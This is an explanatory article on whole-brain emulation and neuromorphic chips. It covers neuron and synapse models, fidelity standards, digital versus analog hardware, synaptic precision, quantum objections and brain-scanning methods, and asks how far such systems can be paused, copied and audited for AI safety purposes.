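# Whole-brain emulation and neuromorphic hardware: can brain-like systems be copied, paused and audited, and what follows for AI safety

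## What brain emulation and neuromorphic hardware are

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to reproduce a particular brain as a running computer model whose inner workings match the original's. Neuromorphic hardware consists of computer chips modelled on the brain. These chips have many simple units that imitate nerve cells, and their memory is placed where the computing happens. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and in May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, called the goal "likely a few decades away". Neuromorphic chips already exist, mostly as research machines.

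Brain emulation grew out of neuroscience and speculation about the far future, while neuromorphic engineering owes a lot to the wish to compute with less electricity. Both raise the practical question of how much control people have over such a system once it is running. Everything an ordinary AI model has learned is stored in a file of numbers, so engineers can stop the program, copy the file and inspect it. Some brain-like systems also allow this and others do not, depending mostly on where they store what they have learned.

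### Neurons, synapses and weights

A neuron is a nerve cell. According to Zhang's *Basic Neural Units of the Brain* (2019), signals from other neurons add up as a voltage across its outer membrane, and when the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron sends out a brief electrical pulse called an action potential, or spike. A synapse is the contact point where one neuron passes its signal to another. *Dynamic Control of Synaptic Adhesion and Organizing Molecules in Synaptic Plasticity* reports that at most synapses in the brain, the spike makes the sending cell release chemicals into a narrow gap, and the receiving cell responds to them.

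Some synapses have a strong effect on the receiving cell and others a weak one. In a computer model that strength becomes a number, the weight. One of the simplest models in use, the integrate-and-fire neuron, needs little more than this line:

V(t+1) = a·V(t) + w₁s₁(t) + w₂s₂(t) + …

Here V is the neuron's voltage, and a is a number slightly below 1, which makes the voltage leak away over time. Each s is 1 if the corresponding neighbour has just spiked and 0 otherwise, and each w is the weight of the synapse from that neighbour. When V passes the threshold, the neuron spikes and V drops back to rest.

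For example, a neuron might have a threshold of 1, a leak of a = 0.9, and two neighbours with weights 0.6 and 0.5. A spike from the first neighbour lifts V to 0.6. If the second neighbour spikes one step later, V reaches 0.54 + 0.5 = 1.04 and the neuron fires. If the second spike comes three steps later, V reaches only about 0.94 and the neuron does not fire. The weights are the same in both runs, but the outcome differs because less voltage is left over from the first spike. A full description of the system at any moment, called its state, therefore has to include the momentary activity as well as the weights.

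Plasticity is the change in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns. In the equation above, it would be an extra rule that alters the w's as the network runs. Many brain models leave that rule out. Such a frozen-weight model can respond to its inputs but can't learn from them. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for living systems in general. They use "weak computation" for cases where a system's parameters stay constant while it works, and "strong computation" for cases where its inputs, state and outputs feed back into the parameters, as they do in a living brain.

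A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. It leaves out other properties of the nervous system, most importantly how strong each connection is.

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, thinks this number has weaker support than its popularity suggests, and finds estimates from 61 to 99 billion. Estimates of the number of synapses vary more. Gawrylewski, in *The brain, solved*, gives about 100 trillion, while Zhang's tutorial gives up to 1,000 trillion. At one byte per synaptic weight, the lower count would take 100 terabytes. This is well within what a data centre can store, so the number of weights is not what makes a brain hard to copy.

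### The idea of emulation

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford, developed the idea in a 2008 roadmap that the field still treats as its starting point. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts their distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation reproduces its target's outputs by any method, while an emulation reproduces them by implementing the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Which level is enough remains in dispute. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, because they reproduce certain aspects of human behaviour with an architecture unlike the brain's.

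How much of a brain counts as "whole" is also a convention. The full report requires at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain, while the web summary by Zanichelli and colleagues requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

According to the report, an emulation needs three capabilities, one of which is recording a living animal's brain activity. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but only from hundreds or thousands of cells at a time. Microscopes that track fluorescent markers can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but too slowly to detect single spikes in many cell types. No one has yet recorded every spike from every neuron in a whole brain of any species.

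Researchers can also map the brain's structure, but only after the animal has died. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick and image each one. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers have complete maps at this resolution for only a few small animals, including the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000.

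The remaining capability is running a model that combines the structural map with the recordings of neural activity. The map shows which neurons connect to which, but electron microscopy shows little of the chemistry that sets a synapse's strength, so modellers need the recordings to work out how strong the connections are. They can then test the model against recorded activity that they held back, or give it a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

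A brain simulation can be very large without being an emulation. In a September 2026 run reported in *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. They built the network from magnetic resonance images, which show regions and fibre bundles but not single synapses, so the cell-to-cell wiring is a plausible reconstruction rather than a copy of any person's. To save memory, the program regenerates synapses by a fixed procedure when it needs them instead of storing each one. This would presumably not work for a brain that had learned from experience, because the program would have to store the weights that experience had changed.

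In the same run, the simulator delayed spikes by about 76 time steps on average, and by as many as 354, to account for the time signals take to travel along nerve fibres. A complete record of the model's state at a given instant would therefore have to include every spike sent but not yet received. All of this is still data in a computer's memory, and Feng and colleagues note that most simulators store connections, weights, delays and state variables in fairly straightforward data structures.

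### Neuromorphic hardware

An ordinary computer keeps its memory and processor apart and spends much of its time and energy moving data between them. Neuromorphic chips store each neuron's state next to the weights that update it, and they compute only when a spike arrives. Since most neurons are silent at any instant, this can save a great deal of power (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). The chips come in three main forms, and the differences between them matter a lot for copying.

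**Digital chips** represent everything as binary numbers. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks two of them, Intel's Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2, as the most advanced neuromorphic processors. SpiNNaker2, sold by SpiNNcloud Systems, has 152 general-purpose cores, according to *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026). Loihi 2, which researchers still described as recent in October 2026, has 128 cores and room for up to about a million neurons and 120 million synapses. It uses 8 bits for each synaptic connection and up to 24 bits for a neuron's internal state, according to *Robust PnP on a Neuromorphic Processor for Object Pose Estimation* (2026). *Evolutionary Mapping of Neural Networks to Spatial Accelerators* (2026) reports that each core holds its neurons' state and its synaptic memory together. That memory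 is SRAM, which is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off, so anyone who wants to switch the chip off and resume later has to save the contents first.

Intel has also joined 1,152 of these chips into one machine, Hala Point, which went to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. It is the size of a microwave oven and, by Intel's figures, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses on at most 2,600 watts. That is a little over 1% of a human brain's neurons and about 0.1% of its synapses. The usable capacity may be lower than these figures. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes an earlier project that put a model of the fruit fly's connectome, with roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, onto Loihi 2. The project used twelve chips, although one chip nominally has room for the whole model.

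**Mixed analog and digital chips** compute partly through the physical behavior of their circuits. In analog computation, a continuous quantity such as a voltage represents a value directly, without binary digits. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, has small electronic circuits whose voltages rise, leak and trigger pulses much as a neuron's membrane does, so no program has to calculate the equation given earlier. Researchers have used it to imitate insect circuits for navigation. The chip stores its weights as small digital numbers, but the effect of each number depends on the analog circuit it controls, and these circuits differ slightly because of variations in manufacturing.

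**Memristor arrays** go further and make the weight itself a physical property. A memristor is an electronic device with a conductance (a readiness to pass current) that engineers can set and that then stays put, more or less. They arrange the devices in a grid, one at each crossing of a row wire and a column wire, and apply the inputs as voltages on the rows. The current through each device is its conductance times the voltage, and the currents in a column simply add:

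I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …

This is the weighted sum from the neuron equation, with conductances in place of the w's, and the grid computes it for all columns at once. IBM's research chip HERMES has 64 cores of this kind, built from phase-change memory, a material that conducts better or worse depending on how its atoms are arranged. Ulmann and colleagues explain that devices vary, their conductances drift and programming them is imprecise. The stored weights therefore differ from the intended ones, and a network tuned to one array may not work properly on another. They use the term "mortal computation" for cases where what a system has learned is useful only on its own hardware.

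It also matters where the learning took place. Loihi and SpiNNaker chips can learn on the chip, but most neuromorphic processors can't. Users of those processors train a network on conventional hardware and load the result, so a master copy of the intended weights already exists as an ordinary file. The hard cases are systems that have learned on the device or adjusted to it, because that file no longer describes them.

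### Pausing, copying and auditing in four cases

Pausing a system means stopping it with its state intact so that it can later resume from the same point. Copying it means making a second system that has the same state (an exact copy) or at least behaves much like the first (a functional copy). Auditing it means examining its internal state, records and behaviour to judge whether it is safe.

AI safety practice relies on being able to copy, pause and audit a system. If a model misbehaves, its developers can halt it and restore an earlier version, and they can run thousands of identical copies through different tests without one test affecting another. Examiners can also look inside the network for the cause of a behaviour, so they don't have to trust the model's description of itself.

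The table sets out how the four kinds of brain-like system compare on the point that most of this depends on.

| Case | Where it holds the weights | Can anyone read them out? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital emulation | In ordinary computer memory, as numbers | Yes, completely and exactly |
| Digital neuromorphic chip (Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2) | In memory on the chip, as numbers | Yes, exactly, provided the chip's software gives access |
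| Analog neuromorphic chip (BrainScaleS-2, HERMES) | In the conductances of physical devices, or as digital settings that control analog circuits | Digital settings, yes; conductances only by measurement, with some error. Neither fully predicts what another chip would do with the same values |
| Living neural tissue | In the structure and chemistry of the synapses | Not completely, by any current method; the most detailed structural maps require dead tissue |

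The limits in the analog row are less severe than they may look. General-purpose analog computers have had a HALT mode that lets the operator pause the calculation and read off the values. Some designs for memristor arrays use only sixteen well-separated conductance levels (4 bits), which makes each device much easier to read. Even so, two devices at the same nominal level will differ slightly, and a network that has learned on one chip may depend on those differences.

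Living tissue belongs in the comparison because Ulmann and colleagues count neural cultures and organoids (small clumps of tissue grown from cells) among the physical systems that people now use to compute. No list of weights exists for this tissue. Researchers can record part of its activity with electrodes and microscopes and use the recordings to estimate how strongly some cells influence others. But the synapses keep changing during the measurement, so the culture is already slightly different by the time the estimate is ready.

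## What makes an emulation faithful, and whether an analog system can have one

A model of a brain can match the original's behaviour, the activity of its neurons, the causes of that activity, or the features that distinguish it from other brains of the same species. A model can do well on one of these standards and badly on another, so a claim to have emulated a brain means little unless we know which standard the model meets.

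### Four standards of fidelity

Behaviour is the easiest of these to test, but matching behaviour is the weakest evidence that an emulation is faithful. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make something up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

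Researchers can also compare a model's neurons with recordings from the real ones. A match here is harder to fake, but different causes can produce the same recording. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other, or because a third drives both. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often fail to pin down a model's parameters. They want tests that disturb the circuit and check whether the model responds as the animal does. For instance, silencing one of the two neurons would show whether the other depends on it.

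The word "emulation" properly refers to the causal standard. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, state it with an update rule. If x is the state of the brain, I its input and O its output, then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs within some tolerance. An emulation also has to change state by the same rule f as the brain, once its states are translated one-to-one into the brain's.

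If a programmer doubles both weights and the threshold in the integrate-and-fire neuron described earlier, every voltage doubles too, and the neuron still fires at the same moments for the same reasons. This version is an emulation of the first, because dividing its voltages by two translates them into the original ones. A table listing the correct response to every recorded input would also produce the right spikes for those inputs, but nothing in it would correspond to a voltage, and it would give no response to an unrecorded input.

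Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation from an "individual" one. The generic kind shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do. The individual kind keeps most of one brain's memories and skills, and its activity resembles that brain's more than any other's. If the original was a familiar animal, people who knew the animal should recognise the emulation. They also list standards for consciousness and personal identity, but leave them aside.

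Current models of human brains do poorly at capturing individual differences. An article in MedBound Times, by researchers who study such models, reports that most so-called brain twins are barely closer to the real person than a model built on a random stranger's wiring diagram. The stranger is a good control because human brains have so much in common that a model can closely resemble its subject without containing anything specific to that person.

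University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* announces a review led by the engineer Ruohan Zhang. The review's "measurement-defined emulation scale" rates how faithful a model of one person's brain can be by the resolution and completeness of the available measurements, and by whether researchers can keep them up to date. The number of simulated neurons matters much less. CerebroSim is large, but it would presumably not rank high as a copy of a particular person's brain.

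The review proposes building a human twin by combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and a scan of the person's whole brain. Most of the individual synapses would be educated guesses. The Warwick researchers also want to keep updating the twin with new measurements so that it tracks a living person, whereas an emulation has to match its original at the moment of copying and then develop as the original might have done.

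### How much detail is enough

The causal standard applies "at a chosen level of detail", and choosing that level is difficult. Sandberg and Bostrom use a list of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at their 2007 workshop in Oxford.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in general terms, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
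| 3 | Populations of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neurons, with their firing state and changing synapses |
| 5 | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Also concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | Also the way proteins assemble into complexes |
| 9 | Also where those complexes lie inside the cell |
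| 10 | Also the positions and random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The integrate-and-fire neuron belongs to level 4. Models further down the list need more computing power and data but less theory, because the basic mechanics of molecules are better understood than the functions of brain regions.

Emulation is practical only if a modeller can safely ignore everything below some level of detail that is feasible to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces its bits and ignores the currents in its circuits, because ordinary variation in the currents doesn't change the bits. A turbulent fluid has no such cut-off, because predicting its large movements requires modelling the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like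 turbulent fluids in this respect.

In an informal poll, most people at the workshop expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9. Fiala believed that capturing one individual's brain would take at least level 4. The poll is weak evidence because it surveyed only attendees of a workshop on brain emulation, but no experiment has replaced it. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question.

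Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, thinks it skipped a more basic problem. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he complained that the workshop's white paper dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not explicitly address system identification, the task of working out the rules of an unknown system. His criticism seems fair, because a level of detail is useful only if someone can obtain the values it requires, and level 5 requires the properties of the ion channels in every cell.

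Zanichelli and colleagues try to set a floor, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". Their scheme rates models on seven properties:

- the accuracy of the connections
- the share of neurons included
- the variety of cell types
- plasticity
- the detail inside each neuron
- neuromodulation (chemical signals such as dopamine that change how circuits respond)
- resolution in time

At one end of the scheme, a pure simulation has invented wiring, a single type of neuron and fixed weights. At the other end, a model needs a complete connectome with verified synapses, connections that can grow and disappear, neurons divided into compartments, and several neuromodulators that affect one another. A model with fixed weights gets the lowest rating for plasticity, however good its wiring is. A model that meets the minimum is still only a candidate, because researchers have yet to measure how well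 its predictions match the animal.

### Duplicating a brain

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophy paper in the PhilSci-Archive repository, also requires a match in physics. Its main example is a model of a forest fire. Each cell in a grid holds 0 for bare ground, 1 for a tree or 2 for a burning tree, and a 1 next to a 2 becomes a 2 at the next step. A laptop running this model simulates a fire, while a board of matches, spaced so that each one lights its neighbours, duplicates it because the matches burn and their heat spreads the flames. If students light candles one by one according to the rules, the candles burn, but the result is still only a simulation because the students spread the flames.

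The paper applies the same reasoning to a published brain model with a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses. A physical duplicate, relative to that model, would have to meet six conditions:

1. It contains vast numbers of objects with the capacitance, voltage and current of neurons, and others with the measurable properties of synapses.
2. The neuron-like objects produce spikes.
3. The movement of ions drives the dynamics.
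4. Dopamine and enzymes act on the synapse-like objects.
5. The synapse-like objects show short-term and long-term plasticity.
6. The parts have the appropriate connections to one another.

The paper presents this list as an illustration, and other models would give other lists. A digital emulation can't be a duplicate in this sense, because no program could meet the conditions about ions and dopamine, however accurately it calculated their effects.

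The paper relaxes the test for computations, since an electronic and a magnetic circuit can carry out the same logical operation. The duplicate still needs, for each variable, a measurable quantity proportional to it, and its parts must interact as the model specifies. Digital hardware fails even this relaxed test because it typically stores a weight as a pattern of charges in 32 capacitors, and no single quantity in that pattern doubles when the weight doubles. A memristor's conductance does double, so the paper considers analog memristor chips candidates for duplicating simple neural networks.

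Among the four cases compared earlier, the systems that best meet this standard are the hardest to copy. A digital emulation and a digital neuromorphic chip count as simulations, a memristor chip may duplicate a simplified neural network, and living tissue is the thing itself. The memristor chip may qualify because it stores each weight as a physical magnitude, which also makes it hard to copy. Copying and inspection require only the causal standard. Some philosophers think consciousness requires duplication, but that is a separate dispute.

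### Why spike-for-spike agreement is the wrong test

No emulation given the same input as a brain could keep firing the same neurons at the same moments for long. Even the brain itself would fire differently if it received the same input again, so an exact match in firing is not a suitable test of an emulation.

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from neurons in the part of the rat cortex that responds to the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron led to about 28 additional spikes among the cells it connects to and detectably raised the firing rate of the local network. Synapses often fail to transmit a spike, more or less at random, so disturbances of this size must happen all the time.

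London and colleagues calculate that the amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of the stimulus, and they regard this variation as pure noise. A brain could still compute reliably by using firing rates instead of exact spike times, or by producing voltage jumps large and fast enough to stand out from the noise. The researchers rarely saw such jumps, so they think the cortex relies mainly on firing rates.

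Sandberg and Bostrom foresaw this difficulty. Under their strict definition, nobody can simulate a chaotic system, because any small difference in the starting state grows until the model and its target disagree, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. They therefore suggest a softer standard that only requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might have done. To apply this standard, an experimenter would present the same stimulus to the original many times, measure how much its responses vary, and require that the emulation differ from the original by no more than that.

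Suppose a neuron responds to five presentations of a stimulus with 8, 12, 10, 9 and 11 spikes. Any two of these responses differ by 2 spikes on average. An emulated neuron that fires 9 spikes one time and 12 the next is within that limit. So is one that fires exactly 10 spikes every time, since it differs from the real responses by only 1.2 spikes on average. But its responses are far too regular. The emulation has to reproduce the real neuron's amount of variation as well as stay within the limit.

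The permitted error also has to differ between cells. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from layer 4 of the whisker cortex in mice feeling for objects. More than 70% of the spikes came in windows of a few milliseconds after a whisker touched something. The responses varied less than a purely random (Poisson) process would, and often as little as is theoretically possible. Some of the apparent noise in other experiments may therefore come from behaviour that the experimenters didn't control. An emulation that shifted these spikes by twenty milliseconds would be wrong, even if the same shift were harmless in other cells.

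Nobody can return a living brain to an earlier state, so repeated trials on it are never exact repeats. Operators of a digital emulation could start it from the same snapshot a thousand times with different random numbers and measure the variation directly. If they reused the same random numbers too, two runs should agree on every spike. Exact agreement is therefore a sensible test of whether one digital emulation is an exact copy of another, but it is too strict for comparing an emulation with the brain it emulates.

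### Can a digital machine capture a continuous one?

Voltages in a brain or an analog chip vary continuously, while a digital computer works in steps and stores each value to a limited number of digits. A digital emulation might therefore lose something essential.

The theory here goes back to 1941, when Claude Shannon described an idealised version of Vannevar Bush's differential analyzer, an early analog computer. Ulmann and colleagues explain that this general purpose analog computer consists of units that supply constants, add, multiply, and integrate (accumulate a quantity over time). To imitate a leaking voltage x, an engineer connects an integrator's output back to its own input through a multiplier, so that the circuit obeys

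dx/dt = −λx

where λ sets the speed of the leak. Larger circuits solve systems of equations of the form y′ = p(y), where y is a list of quantities and p a list of polynomials.

A digital program approximates the smooth decay in small steps, subtracting λ·x·Δt from x at each step. With λ = 1, a starting value of 1 and steps of 0.01, the program gives 0.3660 after one unit of time, while the exact answer is 0.3679. Steps of 0.001 give 0.3677. Even smaller steps bring the result closer but require more computation.

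This holds far beyond the one example. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, can compute the same functions of real numbers over a bounded, closed range as Shannon's analog machine, provided the analog machine may take its input as a starting value and settle gradually on the answer. Shannon originally required the machine to produce f(t) at the moment t, and under that condition it cannot compute some well-known functions.

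Some idealised analog machines seem able to compute more than a Turing machine can. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a single weight could in principle encode the answers to infinitely many questions, including questions that no Turing machine can settle. But the machine would need unlimited precision and no noise. According to Ulmann and colleagues, if it has to give the right answer even when its quantities are very slightly off, it has exactly the power of a Turing machine. Brains are far from unlimited precision. A spike moves a neuron's voltage through about 100 millivolts, so with a few millivolts of noise a single reading can distinguish a few dozen levels at most.

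The equivalence does not cover speed. An engineer can make an analog circuit run faster by rescaling time, so theorists measure how much computation it does by the length of the path its solution traces. By this measure, analog machines can compute with reasonably short paths the same things that digital machines can compute efficiently. The precision an analog machine has to maintain corresponds to a digital machine's memory. Whether real analog machines can be substantially faster than digital ones is still an open question.

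An analog system can therefore have a digital emulation in principle, if someone knows its equations and starting values. For an analog chip, engineers know the circuit design but have to measure how each device departs from it. For a brain, researchers still have to find many of the equations as well.

### How much precision a synapse needs

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how precisely a brain sets the strength of its synapses. They used electron microscopy to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus. Many synapses there sit on spines, small knobs on the receiving cell's branches, and the size of a spine correlates closely with the strength of its synapse. Bartol and colleagues looked for pairs of synapses that one incoming fibre had made on the same branch. The two synapses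 in each pair had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain adjusts them.

They had fewer than two dozen of these pairs, from three animals. Within a pair, the typical variation in size was about 8%, whereas across all the spines the largest was sixty times the size of the smallest. With a variation of 8%, that range has room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, each roughly 17% larger than the last. Choosing one of 26 possibilities takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. For a brain with 170 trillion synapses, a figure within the range of published estimates, this gives

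170 × 10¹² synapses × 4.7 bits ≈ 8 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 100 terabytes

Rounding each strength to the nearest of the 26 sizes would introduce an error of at most about 8%. Two synapses with the same history can differ by that much, so the rounding meets the standard of staying below the brain's own noise. Some memristor arrays use sixteen conductance levels, which is not far from 26. However, 26 is a minimum estimate from a tiny piece of one brain region in rats, and a finer measurement or another part of the brain might require more bits.

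The precision also suggests that synaptic strengths change slowly. A synapse that transmits one spike in ten must average over about 1,300 spikes to set its strength this accurately, which takes nearly 22 minutes at one spike per second. The strengths in a snapshot should therefore stay roughly valid for much longer than the voltages recorded with them.

The 100 terabytes cover only the strengths of the synapses. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, calculates the storage needed for maps that also record which neurons each synapse joins, where it lies and how large its two sides are. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, about eight times as many as recording a synapse's strength. Adding one neuron's identifier per synapse raises the total to nearly 900 terabytes.

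### Quantum objections

All of this treats the brain as a classical system. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff disagree. They propose that microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape, carry out quantum computations on which consciousness depends. If they are right, a model of spikes and synapses would leave out something important. Quantum computation alone wouldn't put emulation beyond classical computers, which are thought to be able to solve any problem a quantum computer can, but the emulation could require vastly more computation.

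A quantum computation relies on superpositions, in which a system is in several states at once. Contact with the surroundings destroys them, a process called decoherence. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) estimates how fast this happens in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have about a million ions on both sides of the membrane at once. A single collision with a water molecule is enough to fix which side an ion is on. Tegmark concluded that superpositions in neurons and microtubules last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain's processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer.

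Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*. According to *Quantum Models of Mind*, which compares the two sides, they accepted Tegmark's result for whole neurons but not for microtubules, where they thought he had modelled the wrong kind of superposition. With their revised figures, superpositions last about as long as the processes they would have to influence. This reply shows at most that the proposal survives Tegmark's calculation, which is not evidence that microtubules compute anything.

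The physicist Henry Stapp holds a different quantum theory of mind. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), he accepts that decoherence is rapid and says he designed his theory so that decoherence doesn't interfere with the effects he needs. Tegmark's estimate therefore counts against quantum computing in the brain, but not against every theory that gives quantum physics a role in thought.

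Quantum physics rules out a machine that could copy any unknown quantum state perfectly. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what would have to be true for this kind of limit to make perfect copies of a brain impossible in principle. There would have to be quantum events, which he calls "freebits", so unpredictable that nobody could even assign them probabilities. Chaotic processes would have to amplify these events until they affected what the brain did. Our ignorance of them would also have to go back to the state of the early universe, since otherwise someone could in principle learn about them by monitoring their sources. Aaronson calls this a tall order.

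The work of London and colleagues makes the amplification, at least, look plausible. But if the amplified events are only noise, an emulation with different noise is no less faithful. Aaronson's argument concerns a perfect copy, which would do exactly what the original was about to do. It counts against predicting a particular person's decisions, but it doesn't rule out a copy whose behaviour falls within the person's normal range. The argument also applies only to copying a brain into a machine, since a digital emulation already consists of ordinary bits.

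### The cost of changing medium

A different objection is that, even if another material could do what the brain does, building such a system would take more resources than anyone realistically has. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if some formal description of it accounts for everything the system is known to do, and people can implement that description in a fundamentally different material with realistic resources. Chirimuuta thinks that existing neural network models of the brain meet the resource condition but leave out too many of the brain's abilities. A model of every molecular interaction might capture those abilities, but running it at scale would take unrealistic resources.

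Chirimuuta expects no good compromise because of how brains evolved. If someone signals with an arm and only "up" and "down" count, each position carries one bit. If the angle counts as well, each position carries much more, but the code now depends on having something that bends like an arm. Brains evolved under severe limits on energy, and the human brain runs on about 17 watts. Chirimuuta infers that evolution must have used as many physical properties of cells as it could, including the shapes of proteins and the reactions between them. A modeller could then safely leave out few details. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, there would be no scale separation at any level that is practical to simulate.

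Other philosophers object that computation is by definition independent of its medium, so some other machine could compute whatever the brain computes. Chirimuuta replies that nobody has shown that the brain implements a formal system, and that even if it does, the other machine might have to be a data centre the size of Asia.

That is an adequate reply to the philosophers, but Chirimuuta's own argument has a gap. A mechanism can be indispensable to a cell and still have an effect that is simple to describe. A synapse depends on many molecules, yet Bartol and colleagues expressed its size in about five bits. The molecules may also matter in other ways, such as controlling how the synapse learns, but researchers have to show that case by case and can't infer it from thrift alone. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists have not settled how much detail a model can omit, and she cites a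 highly simplified model of part of the visual cortex that did surprisingly well against a more detailed one.

Engineers are also not bound by the energy limits under which the brain evolved. Chirimuuta quotes about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, more than 100,000 times the power of a brain, and CerebroSim has already run a network of simple model neurons equal in number to the neurons in a human brain. Nobody knows how much simulating the relevant chemistry would add to the resources needed. Chirimuuta offers no estimate but says one would be worth making.

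If she is right, the only feasible way to build an artificial system with human-like intelligence would be to make it from living cells, the hardest of the four cases to copy.

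## Scanning and preserving a brain

To emulate a particular brain, researchers must first take it apart and map its synapses. They have done this for whole worms and flies, but for only about 0.2% of a mouse's brain. No known physical law prevents them from mapping a human brain this way, but they would need thousands of times more equipment than any laboratory has.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

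Technicians preserve the brain by pumping chemical fixatives through it as the animal dies. Then they remove the brain and stain it, usually with osmium or another heavy metal if they plan to use an electron microscope.

Researchers then cut the brain into thin sections. A large brain has to be cut into slabs first. Slabs about a millimetre thick have worked reliably so far, though clean cuts get harder as brains get bigger. The final sections are typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick. They have to be this thin because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across, and the gap between two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues say most researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on each side.

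After imaging, software aligns the pictures and traces each neuron through them. It can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge parts of different neurons. Even rare alignment errors add up because the fibres are so long. With one image every 20 nanometres, a fibre one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images. The best alignment software misaligns about 0.06% of neighbouring pairs, so the fibre would cross about 30 misaligned pairs, and the software could lose track of it at any of them.

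People then correct the mistakes, which takes most of the labour. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) puts the proofreading for FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, at 33 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron. In mice, correcting just the local branches of a single pyramidal cell, a common and intricate type of neuron in the cortex, takes about 40 hours.

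The result is a large table in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses that neuron j makes onto neuron i. Nearly all the entries are zero. Mineault points out that the table omits the strengths and delays of the synapses and the electrical properties of the neurons.

### Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy

An electron microscope can in principle resolve details of 0.23 nanometres, far finer than tracing neurons requires. Some machines send the beam through a thin section. Others scan the surface of a block, remove a thin layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and scan the new surface. The fastest machines split their beam into 91 beams that scan in parallel. They reach 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but average only 100 to 200 million when sample changes and downtime are included.

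The images show the shapes of cells well because the heavy metals bind to fats and proteins throughout the tissue and make the cell membranes stand out. Because the metals bind so broadly, the images show little of the tissue's chemistry. Receptors that respond to different chemical signals look much alike, and so do ion channels that affect the cell's voltage differently.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of using a finer beam. An ordinary light microscope can't separate two points less than about 250 nanometres apart sideways, or about 550 nanometres apart in depth. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls everything apart evenly. After a 16-fold expansion, points that were 20 nanometres apart sideways are 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for the microscope to separate them.

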